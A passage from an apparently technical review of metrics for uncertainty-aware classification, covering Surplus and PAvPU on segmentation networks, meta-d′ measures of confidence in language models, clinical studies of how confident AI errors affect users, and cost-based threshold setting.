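With the ensemble's sensitivity and specificity, the Surplus would be .56 at 70% accuracy and .12 at 99%. Dividing the covariance by the variance, $a(1-a)$, would remove the effect of accuracy and leave USen + USpe − 1, which is .61 for the ensemble at any accuracy. The Surplus is a sound test of whether flags are better than random, but it is not a fair way to compare two networks with very different error rates.

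### Eight networks on street scenes

Ma and colleagues tested eight segmentation networks with the same feature extractor on Cityscapes, the dataset Mukhoti and Gal had used. They ran each network 20 times with dropout on and divided the images into patches of 3×3 pixels. They measured accuracy as mean intersection over union (mIoU), the overlap between the predicted and true regions of a class divided by their combined area, averaged over classes. Six of the networks scored as follows.

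| Network | mIoU | PAvPU | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSANet | .719 | .730 | .310 |
| DMNet | .742 | .719 | .297 |
| APCNet | .742 | .678 | .282 |
| DANet | .756 | .644 | .252 |
| DeepLabV3 | .766 | .660 | .256 |
| DeepLabV3+ | .766 | .686 | .264 |

(The published row for DeepLabV3+ is out of order. The arrangement here is the one that fits the accompanying text.)

PAvPU and Surplus put the eight networks in nearly the same order, and the main change is that DeepLabV3+ drops from joint third to sixth. This supports a narrower claim than the one Ma and colleagues make, which is that the three scores measure different things because no network leads on all of them. PSANet, the least accurate network, came first on PAvPU, so the score did not favour the accurate networks. A threshold that flags a large share of patches as uncertain could produce this pattern. If a network is 95% accurate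 and flags half of its patches, its PAvPU can't exceed .55, because at least 45 of every 50 flagged patches must be correct.

The patches that straddle the edge between two objects are a clearer case. On these, APCNet had a PAvPU of .847, higher than on any single class, and a Surplus of −.004. Chance alone would give this PAvPU if, for example, the network misclassified about 92% of the boundary patches and flagged 92% of these patches at random. The Surplus correctly shows that the flags did not distinguish right from wrong predictions within this group. The flags might still be useful in the image as a whole, because if nearly all boundary patches are wrong, it is sensible to flag nearly all of them. A Surplus computed on boundary patches alone does not measure this benefit.

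### One table for each class

Ma and colleagues recommend reporting both scores separately for each class. The differences between classes were much larger than those between networks. For APCNet, the Surplus ranged from .08 to .46 across the 19 classes.

They also argue that class-level results can change which network looks best. DeepLabV3+ is more accurate overall, but APCNet did better on people, with a PAvPU of .807 against .785 and almost equal Surplus, at .418 and .414. If their table follows the usual Cityscapes numbering, the next class is riders, such as cyclists, and there DeepLabV3+ was far ahead, with .328 against .179. An engineer who cares about everyone on the road would not pick APCNet on this evidence. Averaged over the 19 classes, DeepLabV3+ has the higher Surplus (.31 against .29). This reverses the order of the overall figures and suggests that the gap between the two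 networks is not reliable. The case for separate tables doesn't depend on this comparison, because the problem with melanomas in the skin-lesion study was not visible in the pooled ratios.

### How psychologists separate confidence from performance

Psychologists met the same problem when studying how well people can tell whether their answers are right. In a typical experiment, a person decides which of two faint patterns appeared on a screen and then rates their confidence. Clarke, Birdsall and Tanner distinguished two types of ROC curve in 1959, and researchers now call the decision about the pattern type 1 and the confidence rating type 2.

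*How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) uses a type 2 table with the same four cells as the uncertainty confusion matrix. A confident correct answer is a hit, a flagged correct answer is a miss, a confident error is a false alarm, and a flagged error is a correct rejection. The type 2 hit rate is therefore USpe, and the false-alarm rate is one minus USen. Fleming and Lau criticise phi because it changes with a person's general level of confidence. Someone too modest to claim high confidence will have a low phi however well they know their own mistakes. The area under the type 2 ROC curve, which is the AUROC for errors from the earlier sections, avoids this problem but still rises when the task gets easier.

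Signal detection theory explains why. It assumes that each pattern produces an internal signal, which varies from trial to trial along a bell curve. The two patterns have separate curves, and the distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). The person answers "second pattern" when the signal exceeds a cut-off. Then

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}),$$

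where $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations. Someone who answers "second pattern" on 84% of trials with the second pattern and 16% of trials with the first has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2.

At a d′ of zero, correct answers are lucky guesses, and nobody could tell them from wrong ones. As d′ grows, errors tend to come from signals near the cut-off while many correct answers come from signals far from it, so correct answers become easier to tell from errors. An ideal observer uses all the information in the signal to rate confidence and has no preference for either answer. Its type 2 area is about .66 at a d′ of 1, where 69% of answers are right, and about .90 at a d′ of 3, where 93% are right. The observer judges confidence perfectly in both cases, so the area differs only because the task is easier at the higher d′.

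Maniscalco and Lau (2012), in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, proposed a measure called meta-d′ to correct for this. It is the d′ an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings a person gave. Dividing it by the person's real d′ gives an efficiency ratio. A ratio of 1 means the ratings use all the available evidence, and a ratio of 0.7 means 30% of it is lost between the answer and the rating.

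The method needs a task with two alternatives, because d′ is meaningless without them. It also assumes that the signal for each alternative follows a bell curve, and *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2014) gives both curves the same width for simplicity. Fleming and Lau add that the difficulty should stay roughly constant within an experiment.

Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on data from earlier experiments. From the hardest to the easiest tasks, phi rose by 1.3 standard deviations on average, the type 2 area by 2.3 and meta-d′ by 2.5. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ fell by only 0.18. (Phi fell with accuracy in the X-ray example because sensitivity and specificity stayed fixed there. In these experiments, people's confidence became more informative as the task got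 easier, which outweighed the growing rarity of errors.)

When the same people returned on another day, the ratio's reliability was only .42 even with 400 trials, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. *Measuring metacognitive performance* also reports that the ratio has poor reliability and still depends somewhat on performance.

### Applying the ratio to language models

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) tested three language models from 2025 on three two-choice tasks. The models judged whether a text was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence. They gave each answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 5 in the same reply. Each model answered 20,000 items on the first task and 10,000 on each of the others, so chance has little effect on the results.

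| Model | Task | d′ | Type 2 area | meta-d′/d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Positive or negative | 3.24 | .874 | .86 |
| GPT-5 | Speech or writing | 2.31 | .726 | .87 |
| GPT-5 | Deleted "the" | 2.84 | .772 | .83 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Positive or negative | 3.24 | .805 | .69 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Speech or writing | 2.52 | .629 | .65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Deleted "the" | 1.26 | .565 | .71 |
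| Mistral-Medium-2508 | Positive or negative | 3.27 | .852 | .90 |
| Mistral-Medium-2508 | Speech or writing | 2.30 | .668 | .77 |
| Mistral-Medium-2508 | Deleted "the" | 1.24 | .546 | .69 |

DeepSeek's type 2 area fell from .805 on the first task to .565 on the third, while its ratio stayed at about .7. The area alone would suggest that DeepSeek was much worse at recognising its own mistakes on the third task. Across the nine rows, the type 2 area had a rank correlation of .9 with d′. The area and the ratio can also rank results differently. DeepSeek on the first task has a larger area than Mistral on the second (.805 against .668) but a lower ratio (.69 against .77).

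Task difficulty probably doesn't account for the whole fall in the areas. The models used the full confidence scale only on the first task, and tied ratings pull the area towards .5. When Servajean and Servajean compared different models on the same task, the area and the ratio mostly led to the same conclusion. The ratio therefore matters most for comparing tasks of different difficulty.

Most questions people ask language models have more than two possible answers, and Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, argues that meta-d′ does not apply to such questions. If researchers apply it to open-ended answers by treating "correct" and "incorrect" as the two alternatives, d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table, and their ratio is close to 1 whatever the model does. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) also restricts meta-d′ to two-choice tasks, and uses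 the type 2 hit and false-alarm rates instead.

Cacioli's substitute is the share of the uncertainty about correctness that the confidence score removes:

$$\frac{H(\text{correct}) - H(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

where $H$ is entropy. For the X-ray ensemble, treating the flag as the confidence score, this is (.268 − .216)/.268 = .19, with entropy in bits. Knowing whether the ensemble flagged an image removes about a fifth of the uncertainty about whether it was right.

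Cacioli tested four small open models on 5,000 trivia questions, using the average log-probability of the words in each answer as the confidence score. The new measure ranged from .15 for Gemma-2 to .30 for the base version of Llama 3. Pooled figures hid differences between subjects, much as they do between classes of object. Gemma-2, for example, scored .28 on pop culture and .08 on science and technology. The new measure ranked the four models in the same order as the ordinary type 2 area.

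Separating confidence from accuracy requires measuring accuracy properly. An earlier version of the study reported that the more accurate a model was, the less informative its confidence. That pattern came largely from faulty marking. The automatic marker rejected many correct answers inside longer sentences, including 53% of one model's correct answers, which made a wordy model look inaccurate. After the marking was corrected, the pattern weakened on the trivia questions and disappeared on a second dataset.

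### Why a user may want both

A user can reasonably argue that separating accuracy from uncertainty doesn't matter in practice. A hospital uses a classifier and its flags together, so it benefits from fewer errors whether the predictions or the flags improved. For this reason, Traub and colleagues designed AUGRC to reflect both accuracy and ranking.

Cacioli's results support this reply. Suppose each model answers only the half of the questions on which it is most confident.

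| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Uncertainty removed | Accuracy on the answered half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 47.8% | .30 | 74.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 58.4% | .26 | 82.8% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 62.7% | .15 | 80.1% |

The base model has the most informative confidence and gains the most from abstaining, but it still gives the least accurate answers. Gemma-2 is the most accurate model overall, but the instruction-tuned Llama overtakes it when both can abstain. A user who chose by accuracy alone or by confidence alone would not pick the best model at this coverage.

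The reply justifies combining accuracy and uncertainty in a score, but it doesn't justify UAcc. A user who sends every flagged image to a radiologist gains nothing when the flagged predictions are wrong, yet UAcc is higher when they are. The costs from the previous section, selective risk at a given coverage and AUGRC don't have this fault. Ma and colleagues propose reporting accuracy, Surplus and PAvPU side by side, and accuracy and Surplus are the more useful of the three. A researcher testing whether a new method improves the uncertainty estimates should use a different score from a hospital choosing a system.

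| Question | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| How often is the model right? | Accuracy |
| How often are its confident answers wrong? | Selective risk, with coverage |
| How good is the whole system if the threshold may vary? | AUGRC |
| What does the whole system cost at a known price? | Total cost of the four cells |
| Is a flagged prediction likely to be wrong? | UPre |
| Are the flags better than random ones? | Phi or Surplus |
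| Do right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones? | AUROC |
| How much of the evidence behind a two-choice answer reaches the confidence rating? | meta-d′/d′ |
| How often did certainty match correctness, with both kinds of mismatch counted equally? | UAcc |

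## How much more a confident error should count

Uncertainty accuracy (UAcc) penalizes a confident error and a flagged correct answer equally. Asgharnezhad and colleagues use UAcc but call the confident error the worst outcome. Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, or Don't Predict*, call it the most dangerous because people accept such predictions without checking them. Other papers add that the error can carry over into later decisions, or that it makes users distrust correct answers too. The evidence for these reasons is uneven.

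### Whether people catch unflagged errors

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes, each with its own treatment. The clinicians first worked without AI. Then about half saw all of an AI's predictions. For the rest, the AI withheld its wrong predictions, along with a few right ones, and displayed a message saying that it deferred to the clinician. The results below cover only the predictions chosen for withholding, about 89% of which were wrong.

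| What the clinician saw | Correct decisions | Treated without need | Left untreated despite need |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The AI's prediction | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A notice that the AI deferred | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Clinicians who saw the unflagged errors decided worse than they had alone, and flagging recovered only five of the twelve points lost. Flagged cases ended in a wrong decision 45% of the time, compared with 50% for unflagged ones. The cases were hard and the margins of error are wide, so the exact gap is uncertain. As in the skin-lesion simulation, the benefit of a flag depends on who takes over the case.

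*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a much larger effect in a study by Dratsch and colleagues, who gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build up the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

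Two pathology studies look far more reassuring. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts abandoned a correct judgment to follow wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure did not make this happen more often, but it made the resulting errors larger. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), AI assistance turned a wrong diagnosis into a right one in 9.1% of 5,264 readings. Accuracy fell in 0.6%, and only 0.2% met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error.

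These percentages are shares of all readings, including those where the AI was right, while the mammography figures cover only wrong suggestions. If an AI is wrong on 2% of cases and readers adopt half of its errors, only 1% of readings are harmed. The harm per confident error can therefore be high even when the total is low, and a metric has to weight errors by the harm per error.

Users of language models often have only the text to judge by. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a model's explanations and estimate how likely its answers were to be right. The models' probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of .75 to .78, but the readers' estimates reached only .59 to .60. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

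In effect, many answers that the model had internally marked as doubtful reached the reader as confident ones. Readers did better when the wording matched the model's confidence, with phrases such as "I am not sure", but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most of them lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. (The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, all long out of date.)

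### Errors in later decisions

An unflagged error can do further damage if other steps build on it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that a wrong judgment by an AI agent in a business process can become embedded in a chain of execution, evaluation and replanning. The paper does not measure how often this happens or how much damage results.

The argument is plausible, because an error in the first of ten steps can spoil the nine correct ones that follow. A flag would prevent this only if the process stopped and someone corrected the mistake. The extra harm depends on where the error falls in the chain, so it cannot justify one fixed penalty for every confident error.

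### Trust after a confident error

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, measured trust with a betting game that used the same four cells. Participants saw 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with a confidence score. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, and then learned the truth. Answers 11 to 15 were confident errors for one group and correct answers with very low confidence for another. A control group saw informative scores throughout.

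After the five confident errors, participants bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 in the control group, even though the scores were informative again. They also judged the answers less accurately, winning 78% of their bets instead of 89%. In a companion test, a single confident error had no significant effect on the bets. After nine confident errors, participants earned 2.9 cents per answer instead of 5.3.

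Unconfident correct answers reduced bets less than confident errors did, but they hurt later earnings almost as much. The control group gained 5.2 cents per answer after the fifteenth, compared with 4.2 after the unconfident correct answers and 4.0 after the confident errors. The lasting damage from a confident error was therefore only 1.2 times that from an unconfident correct answer. This ratio leaves out the money lost on the five answers themselves, so it measures damaged trust rather than the total cost.

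Users can lose trust over an error only if they discover it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which people discussed reasoning questions with an AI assistant (*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*). When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time, against 67% for one that was always right. Without that feedback, the wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the right one 38%, so being wrong did not make an assistant less persuasive. The researchers had told the assistants which answer to argue for, so the result concerns persuasion more than stated confidence.

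*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) supports the same conclusion. Without help in judging calibration, participants rated their trust in an overconfident AI and a well-calibrated one at 5.2 each. With help, trust in the overconfident AI was 4.4.

Feedback can also teach people to discount an overconfident system. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged an AI's answers from its confidence scores alone and learned after each one whether the AI was right. Participants with an overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten trials but only 19% in the last ten. The scores were too high but still ranked most right answers above wrong ones, so participants could learn a stricter threshold. When higher confidence meant lower accuracy, 44% of participants never learned to use the scores.

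The two main arguments therefore apply to different situations. Users who get no feedback keep trusting the system and accept its errors, while those who get feedback trust it less but can learn to accept fewer errors. Counting both harms in full for every confident error would give those errors too much weight.

### The cost of too many flags

Flagging also has drawbacks. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using an automated aid. In the chest X-ray study, the ensemble had classified most of the images it flagged correctly. A radiologist who keeps finding that the flagged classifications were right might start to approve them without a proper look, and every referral delays a diagnosis. This is an argument, not a measured effect.

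The clinician experiment provides firmer evidence. Withholding predictions brought unneeded treatment back to its original level, but missed treatment stayed at 42%, significantly above the 31% without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken an abstention as a sign that the condition was absent, although all of them had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. In an exploratory comparison, clinicians who had used AI tools before recovered all nine points they had lost to wrong predictions, while the others recovered three of the twelve they had lost.

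Studies of verbal hedging have found different effects. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises one in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" made users accept fewer answers without making their decisions more accurate. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites others in which such phrases led users to check more and rely less on wrong answers. The difference probably depends on whether the hedges accompanied the wrong answers and whether users could check the answers.

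Avoiding errors can also mean giving up many correct answers. In an illustration in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), a model with well-calibrated confidence has to discard more than half of its valid answers to reduce its error rate from 25% to 5%. Per 100 questions, it withholds at least 37 correct answers to remove about 23 errors. This is worthwhile only if an abstention counts as less than about .38 of an error.

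### The ratio implied by uncertainty accuracy

A price on abstention determines exactly how much more a confident error should count than a flagged correct answer. Let $E = TU + FC$ be the total number of errors, which is fixed for a given classifier. The total cost from Chow's scheme, with an abstention cost of $c$, can then be rewritten as

$$FC + c\,(TU + FU) = (1-c)\,FC + c\,FU + cE.$$

The term $cE$ does not depend on the threshold, so only the first two terms matter when choosing the threshold. A confident error should therefore count $(1-c)/c$ times as much as a flagged correct answer.

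| Abstention cost | Weight of a confident error relative to a flagged correct answer | Confidence needed to answer |
|---|---|---|
| .50 | 1 | .50 |
| .25 | 3 | .75 |
| .10 | 9 | .90 |
| .05 | 19 | .95 |
| .01 | 99 | .99 |

UAcc gives both cells the same weight, which corresponds to the first row. With $a$ for accuracy, the cost per case at $c = .5$ is

$$\frac{\text{cost}}{N} = \frac{FC + FU}{2N} + \frac{E}{2N} = 1 - \frac{\text{UAcc} + a}{2}.$$

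For a fixed classifier, maximising UAcc is therefore the same as minimising the cost when an abstention is half as bad as an error. In the ten-prediction example, UAcc and accuracy are both .7, so the cost is .3 per case, or 3 in total, as in the cost table.

With this weighting, a calibrated two-class model never needs to abstain. A hospital that chose its threshold by UAcc might therefore flag no cases, even if it considered a missed diagnosis twenty times as bad as a second reading.

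Researchers who call a confident error the worst outcome but choose the threshold by UAcc therefore apply two incompatible standards. Replacing $FC + FU$ with $(1-c)\,FC + c\,FU$ would remove the conflict for a fixed classifier. A comparison of classifiers with different accuracies must also include the term $cE$.

### Errors that differ by class

A single ratio gives all confident errors the same weight. *Not Just How Much, But Where* studies diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease in which missing a severe case can cause irreversible harm, while a false alarm leads only to another examination.

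Suppose a model gives an eye a 90% chance of mild disease and a 10% chance of severe disease. Missing severe disease has a loss of 20, an unneeded follow-up has a loss of 1, and referral to a specialist has a loss of .5. Answering "mild" then has an expected loss of .1 × 20 = 2, and answering "severe" has an expected loss of .9 × 1 = .9. The model should refer the patient because referral has the lowest expected loss, but a rule based on the highest probability would accept "mild" at any threshold up to .9.

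The paper's main safety measure is the critical false negative rate. Among the severe cases on which the model answers, it is the share that the model labels as safe. To lower this rate, the paper flags images by how uncertain the model is about the severe classes in particular. It runs the model 30 times on each image and computes, for each class $k$,

$$C_k = \frac{\text{variance of } p_k}{2 \times \text{average of } p_k}.$$

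The $C_k$ values for all classes add up to approximately the mutual information, so each is one class's approximate contribution to it. Dividing by the average probability keeps rare classes from having negligible values. A class with an average probability of .5 and a standard deviation of .1 has the same $C_k$, .01, as a class with an average of .02 and a standard deviation of .02, although its variance is 25 times as large.

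In a test on held-out images from a collection of 39,970 eye photographs, flagging by the severe classes' values reduced selective risk by 34.7% compared with flagging by mutual information. The method does not need exact figures for how harmful each error is, but someone has to decide which classes are critical. In the skin-lesion study, a doctor could easily have named melanoma as one.

### How much an error counts by rank

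The areas under the curves also assign a weight to each error, which depends on its position in the confidence ranking. An error at rank $r$ adds $1/k$ to the selective risk whenever the model answers $k \ge r$ cases, so its contribution to AURC is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=r}^{N}\frac{1}{k}.$$

It adds only $1/N$ to the generalised risk at each of those coverages. With the trapezoidal rule, it contributes $(N - r + \tfrac{1}{2})/N^2$ to AUGRC. (The appendix by Traub and colleagues gives $(N - r - 1)/N^2$, which is apparently a mistake because an error at rank $N$ would then have a negative weight.) For ten cases, the weights are as follows.

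| Rank of the error | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in AURC | .293 | .193 | .143 | .085 | .034 | .010 |
| Weight in AUGRC | .095 | .085 | .075 | .055 | .025 | .005 |

The errors in the ten-prediction example have ranks 3, 8 and 10. Their AURC weights add up to .187 and their AUGRC weights to .105, which match the values found earlier.

AURC's weights are larger at every rank, so a fair comparison requires dividing each metric's weights by their average, which is .1 for AURC and .05 for AUGRC. The top-ranked error then counts 2.9 times as much as an average one in AURC and 1.9 times as much in AUGRC. With 10,000 cases, the factors are 9.8 and 2.0. Relative to the average, AURC's top weight grows with the logarithm of the test set's size, while AUGRC's never exceeds 2.

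Traub and colleagues consider AURC's weights on confident errors excessive, and the mislabelled images in their CIFAR-10 example show how such weights can penalise a model for mistakes in the labels. Labelling mistakes matter most among the most confident predictions because real errors are rarest there. If a model is right on 99.9% of its most confident predictions and 0.5% of the labels are wrong, about five in six of the apparent errors in that group would be labelling mistakes. It is worth checking such cases by hand before using them to choose between two methods.

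AURC penalises confident errors more, which may appeal to someone who regards them as the worst outcome. The extra weight comes from dividing by the number of answered cases, and nothing in the evidence on harm suggests that weighting. In the cost formula, a confident error adds 1 however many cases the model answers. A user who expects abstentions to carry a low penalty can directly give low penalties more weight, as Estienne and colleagues do with ECUAS at $n = 0$.

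Whether people see the confidence score also matters. If a system accepts every prediction above .75, an error at .99 does the same damage as one at .76. If it displays the score, people may find the .99 prediction more persuasive. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their own decisions about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high. An extra penalty for very high confidence is therefore easier to justify when scores are displayed, though the effect in the experiment was small.

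### A score weighted by confidence

Shahnazari and colleagues proposed Confidence-Weighted Selective Accuracy (CWSA) to penalise an error more when the model is more confident. With a threshold of $\tau$, an answered prediction with confidence $q$ has the weight

$$\phi(q) = \frac{q - \tau}{1 - \tau},$$

which is 0 at the threshold and 1 at full confidence. CWSA adds the weights of the right answers, subtracts those of the wrong ones and divides by the number of answers. A variant, CWSA+, leaves out the subtraction. At a threshold of .75, the six answered predictions in the example have weights of .96, .88, .80, .60, .40 and .20, and the third is wrong. This gives

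$$\text{CWSA} = \frac{3.04 - .80}{6} = .37, \qquad \text{CWSA+} = \frac{3.04}{6} = .51.$$

They list five axioms for such scores:

- A right answer earns more when its confidence is higher.
- A wrong answer costs more when its confidence is higher.
- Changing the label of a flagged prediction has no effect.
- CWSA+ lies between 0 and 1.
- Of two models with the same predictions, the one with higher confidence on right answers and lower confidence on wrong ones scores better in expectation.

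They call the last property responsiveness to calibration, but it describes separation between right and wrong answers. The property can also fail when a prediction crosses the threshold. If the confidence of the right answer at .70 in the example rose to .76, CWSA would fall from .37 to .33, because the answer would add almost nothing to the total but would increase the number of answers the total is divided by.

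They tested the scores on networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and on artificial models with 1,000 predictions each. One artificial model, which they call "calibrated", gave right answers a confidence of .8 to 1 and wrong answers .5 to .7. Another, overconfident model gave every answer a confidence of .9 to 1. Both were right about 94% of the time. A threshold of .75 would remove all of the "calibrated" model's errors, but no threshold would reliably separate the overconfident model's errors from its right answers. Yet the overconfident model had the higher CWSA at six of the seven published thresholds.

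| Threshold | .50 | .60 | .70 | .80 | .90 | .95 | .99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Calibrated" model | .731 | .672 | .592 | .483 | .320 | .159 | .029 |
| Overconfident model | .797 | .774 | .758 | .653 | .494 | .157 | .043 |

Some of these figures must be wrong. At a threshold of .99, all the "calibrated" model's answers were right, so its CWSA should equal its CWSA+, but the published values are .029 and .507. The result at .50 does follow from the formula. Both models answer every case there, and the overconfident model gains more from extra confidence on its many right answers than it loses on its few errors. AURC ranked the two models correctly, at about .002 and .054.

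The linear reward causes this. If an answer is right with probability $p$, reporting a confidence of $q$ adds $(2p - 1)\,\phi(q)$ to the expected total. When $p$ is above one half, this amount grows with $q$, so a model that is right 60% of the time scores best by reporting full confidence. If the model in the ten-prediction example reported full confidence in every answer, its CWSA would rise from .37 to .40. At an abstention cost of .25, its total cost would rise from 2 to 3, because all three errors would go unflagged.

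## How the threshold is set and whether it holds on new data

Every count in an uncertainty-aware confusion matrix depends on the threshold. In the ten-prediction example, raising it from .75 to .96 changes all four cells. Researchers choose the threshold in very different ways.

| Threshold | TC | FC | FU | TU | USen | USpe | UPre | UAcc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .75 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | .67 | .71 | .50 | .70 |
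| .96 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 1.00 | .29 | .38 | .50 |

The higher threshold removes the only confident error, but UAcc falls by 0.2 because the model also flags three more correct answers. Either row alone could easily mislead a reader about the model.

### Rules in use

Besides the average uncertainty on validation data, which they used for their street scenes, Mukhoti and Gal suggested a point between the lowest and highest uncertainty:

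$$u_{\text{threshold}} = u_{\min} + t\,(u_{\max} - u_{\min}),$$

where the user picks $t$ between 0 and 1. The next table applies these and other common rules to the ten predictions, with uncertainty equal to one minus confidence.

| Rule | Confidence threshold | TC | FC | FU | TU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway between lowest and highest (t = .5) | .75 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Midpoint between the averages for right and wrong answers | .75 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
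| Average | .78 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Median | .83 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Highest UAcc, first solution | .70 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Highest UAcc, second solution | .55 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Coverage of 80% | .60 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest coverage with at most 20% errors among the answers | .70 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The average and the median can be computed without labels, but they do not take errors into account. The average rule would flag some predictions even from a network that never made a mistake, and the median rule would flag half. The average rule also flags a different share of cases for each model and each uncertainty score, which complicated the comparison of the street-scene networks.

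A threshold set partway between the lowest and highest confidence depends heavily on those two predictions. If the lowest of the ten confidences were .15 instead of .51, the halfway point would drop from .75 to .57, and the model would answer two more cases, one of them wrongly.

The midpoint between the two averages, which the AvUC training loss uses, does require labels. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, this midpoint gives the highest possible sum of sensitivity and specificity. But it doesn't account for how rare or how harmful errors are, and a few errors can shift it a lot. Without the error at .95, the midpoint in the example would be .69.

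Asgharnezhad and colleagues picked their entropy threshold of 0.3 by looking at how the four ratios changed on the chest X-rays. The ratios they reported therefore come from the same images used to choose the threshold, which may suit new images less well. Choosing the threshold that maximizes UAcc on separate validation data avoids this problem but keeps the implied abstention penalty of one half. In the example, UAcc also doesn't determine which threshold to use, since it is .8 with either seven or nine answers, although giving nine answers produces twice as many confident errors.

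A fixed coverage suits a clinic whose staff can review only so many cases. It controls the workload but not the error rate, which can rise steeply as coverage extends to less confident predictions. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10 that classified 92.9% of 10,000 test images correctly. With predictions ranked by entropy, the 5,000 most confident contained 8 errors, the top 8,000 contained 98 and the top 9,000 contained 281. Raising coverage from 80% to 90% therefore added 183 errors, more than the first 80% contained.

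### Thresholds computed from costs

If a user knows the abstention cost $c$, with the cost of an error set to 1, the most convenient threshold is $1-c$, from Chow's rule, but it works only if the model is calibrated. A clinic with $c = .1$ would accept predictions with a confidence of .9 or more. If only 80% of the predictions at .9 were correct, accepting one would cost .2 on average, while a referral would cost .1.

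The usual check is the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions. With the ten predictions split into two groups at .75, the calculation is

$$\text{ECE} = \tfrac{6}{10}\,|.833 - .910| + \tfrac{4}{10}\,|.500 - .590| = .08.$$

With five groups of width .1, the same predictions give a calibration error of .21. One of these groups contains only the wrong answer with confidence .60, so the gap between its confidence and accuracy is .60. In small groups, this gap mostly reflects chance, and a calibration error means little without the grouping and the number of cases.

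A low calibration error doesn't guarantee a good threshold either. Suppose a model gives 90% of its predictions a confidence of .99 and is right on 99% of them. It gives the rest a confidence of .80 but is right on only 60% of them. The calibration error is just .02 because the second group is small, but that is the group for which the threshold matters. At $c = .25$, Chow's rule accepts these predictions, with an average loss of .40 each, when referring them would give a loss of .25 each.

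### Rescaling the scores

Calibration methods change the scores, which can move cases between cells even when the ranking stays the same. In a two-class problem, temperature scaling with a constant of 2 replaces the odds of each prediction with their square root. A confidence of .90 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes .75 (3 to 1). The effect on the ten predictions is as follows.

| Scores | Threshold | TC | FC | FU | TU | AURC |
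|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | .75 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | .187 |
| Rescaled | .75 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | .187 |
| Rescaled | .63 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | .187 |

If an engineer corrects the scores but keeps the old threshold, the model flags two more correct answers. Lowering the threshold to .63 restores the original table. AURC is the same in both cases, because it depends only on the order of the predictions.

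Estienne and colleagues consider this a major flaw in AURC. Rabanser and Papernot argue that a correction that preserves the order leaves the accepted cases unchanged at any given coverage, so it cannot improve selective classification at that coverage. Both points are right, but for different users. Good ranking is enough for users who will set the threshold on labelled data from the same model, since the threshold then moves with the scores, but not for those who compute the threshold from a cost, copy it from another paper or keep it after a model update.

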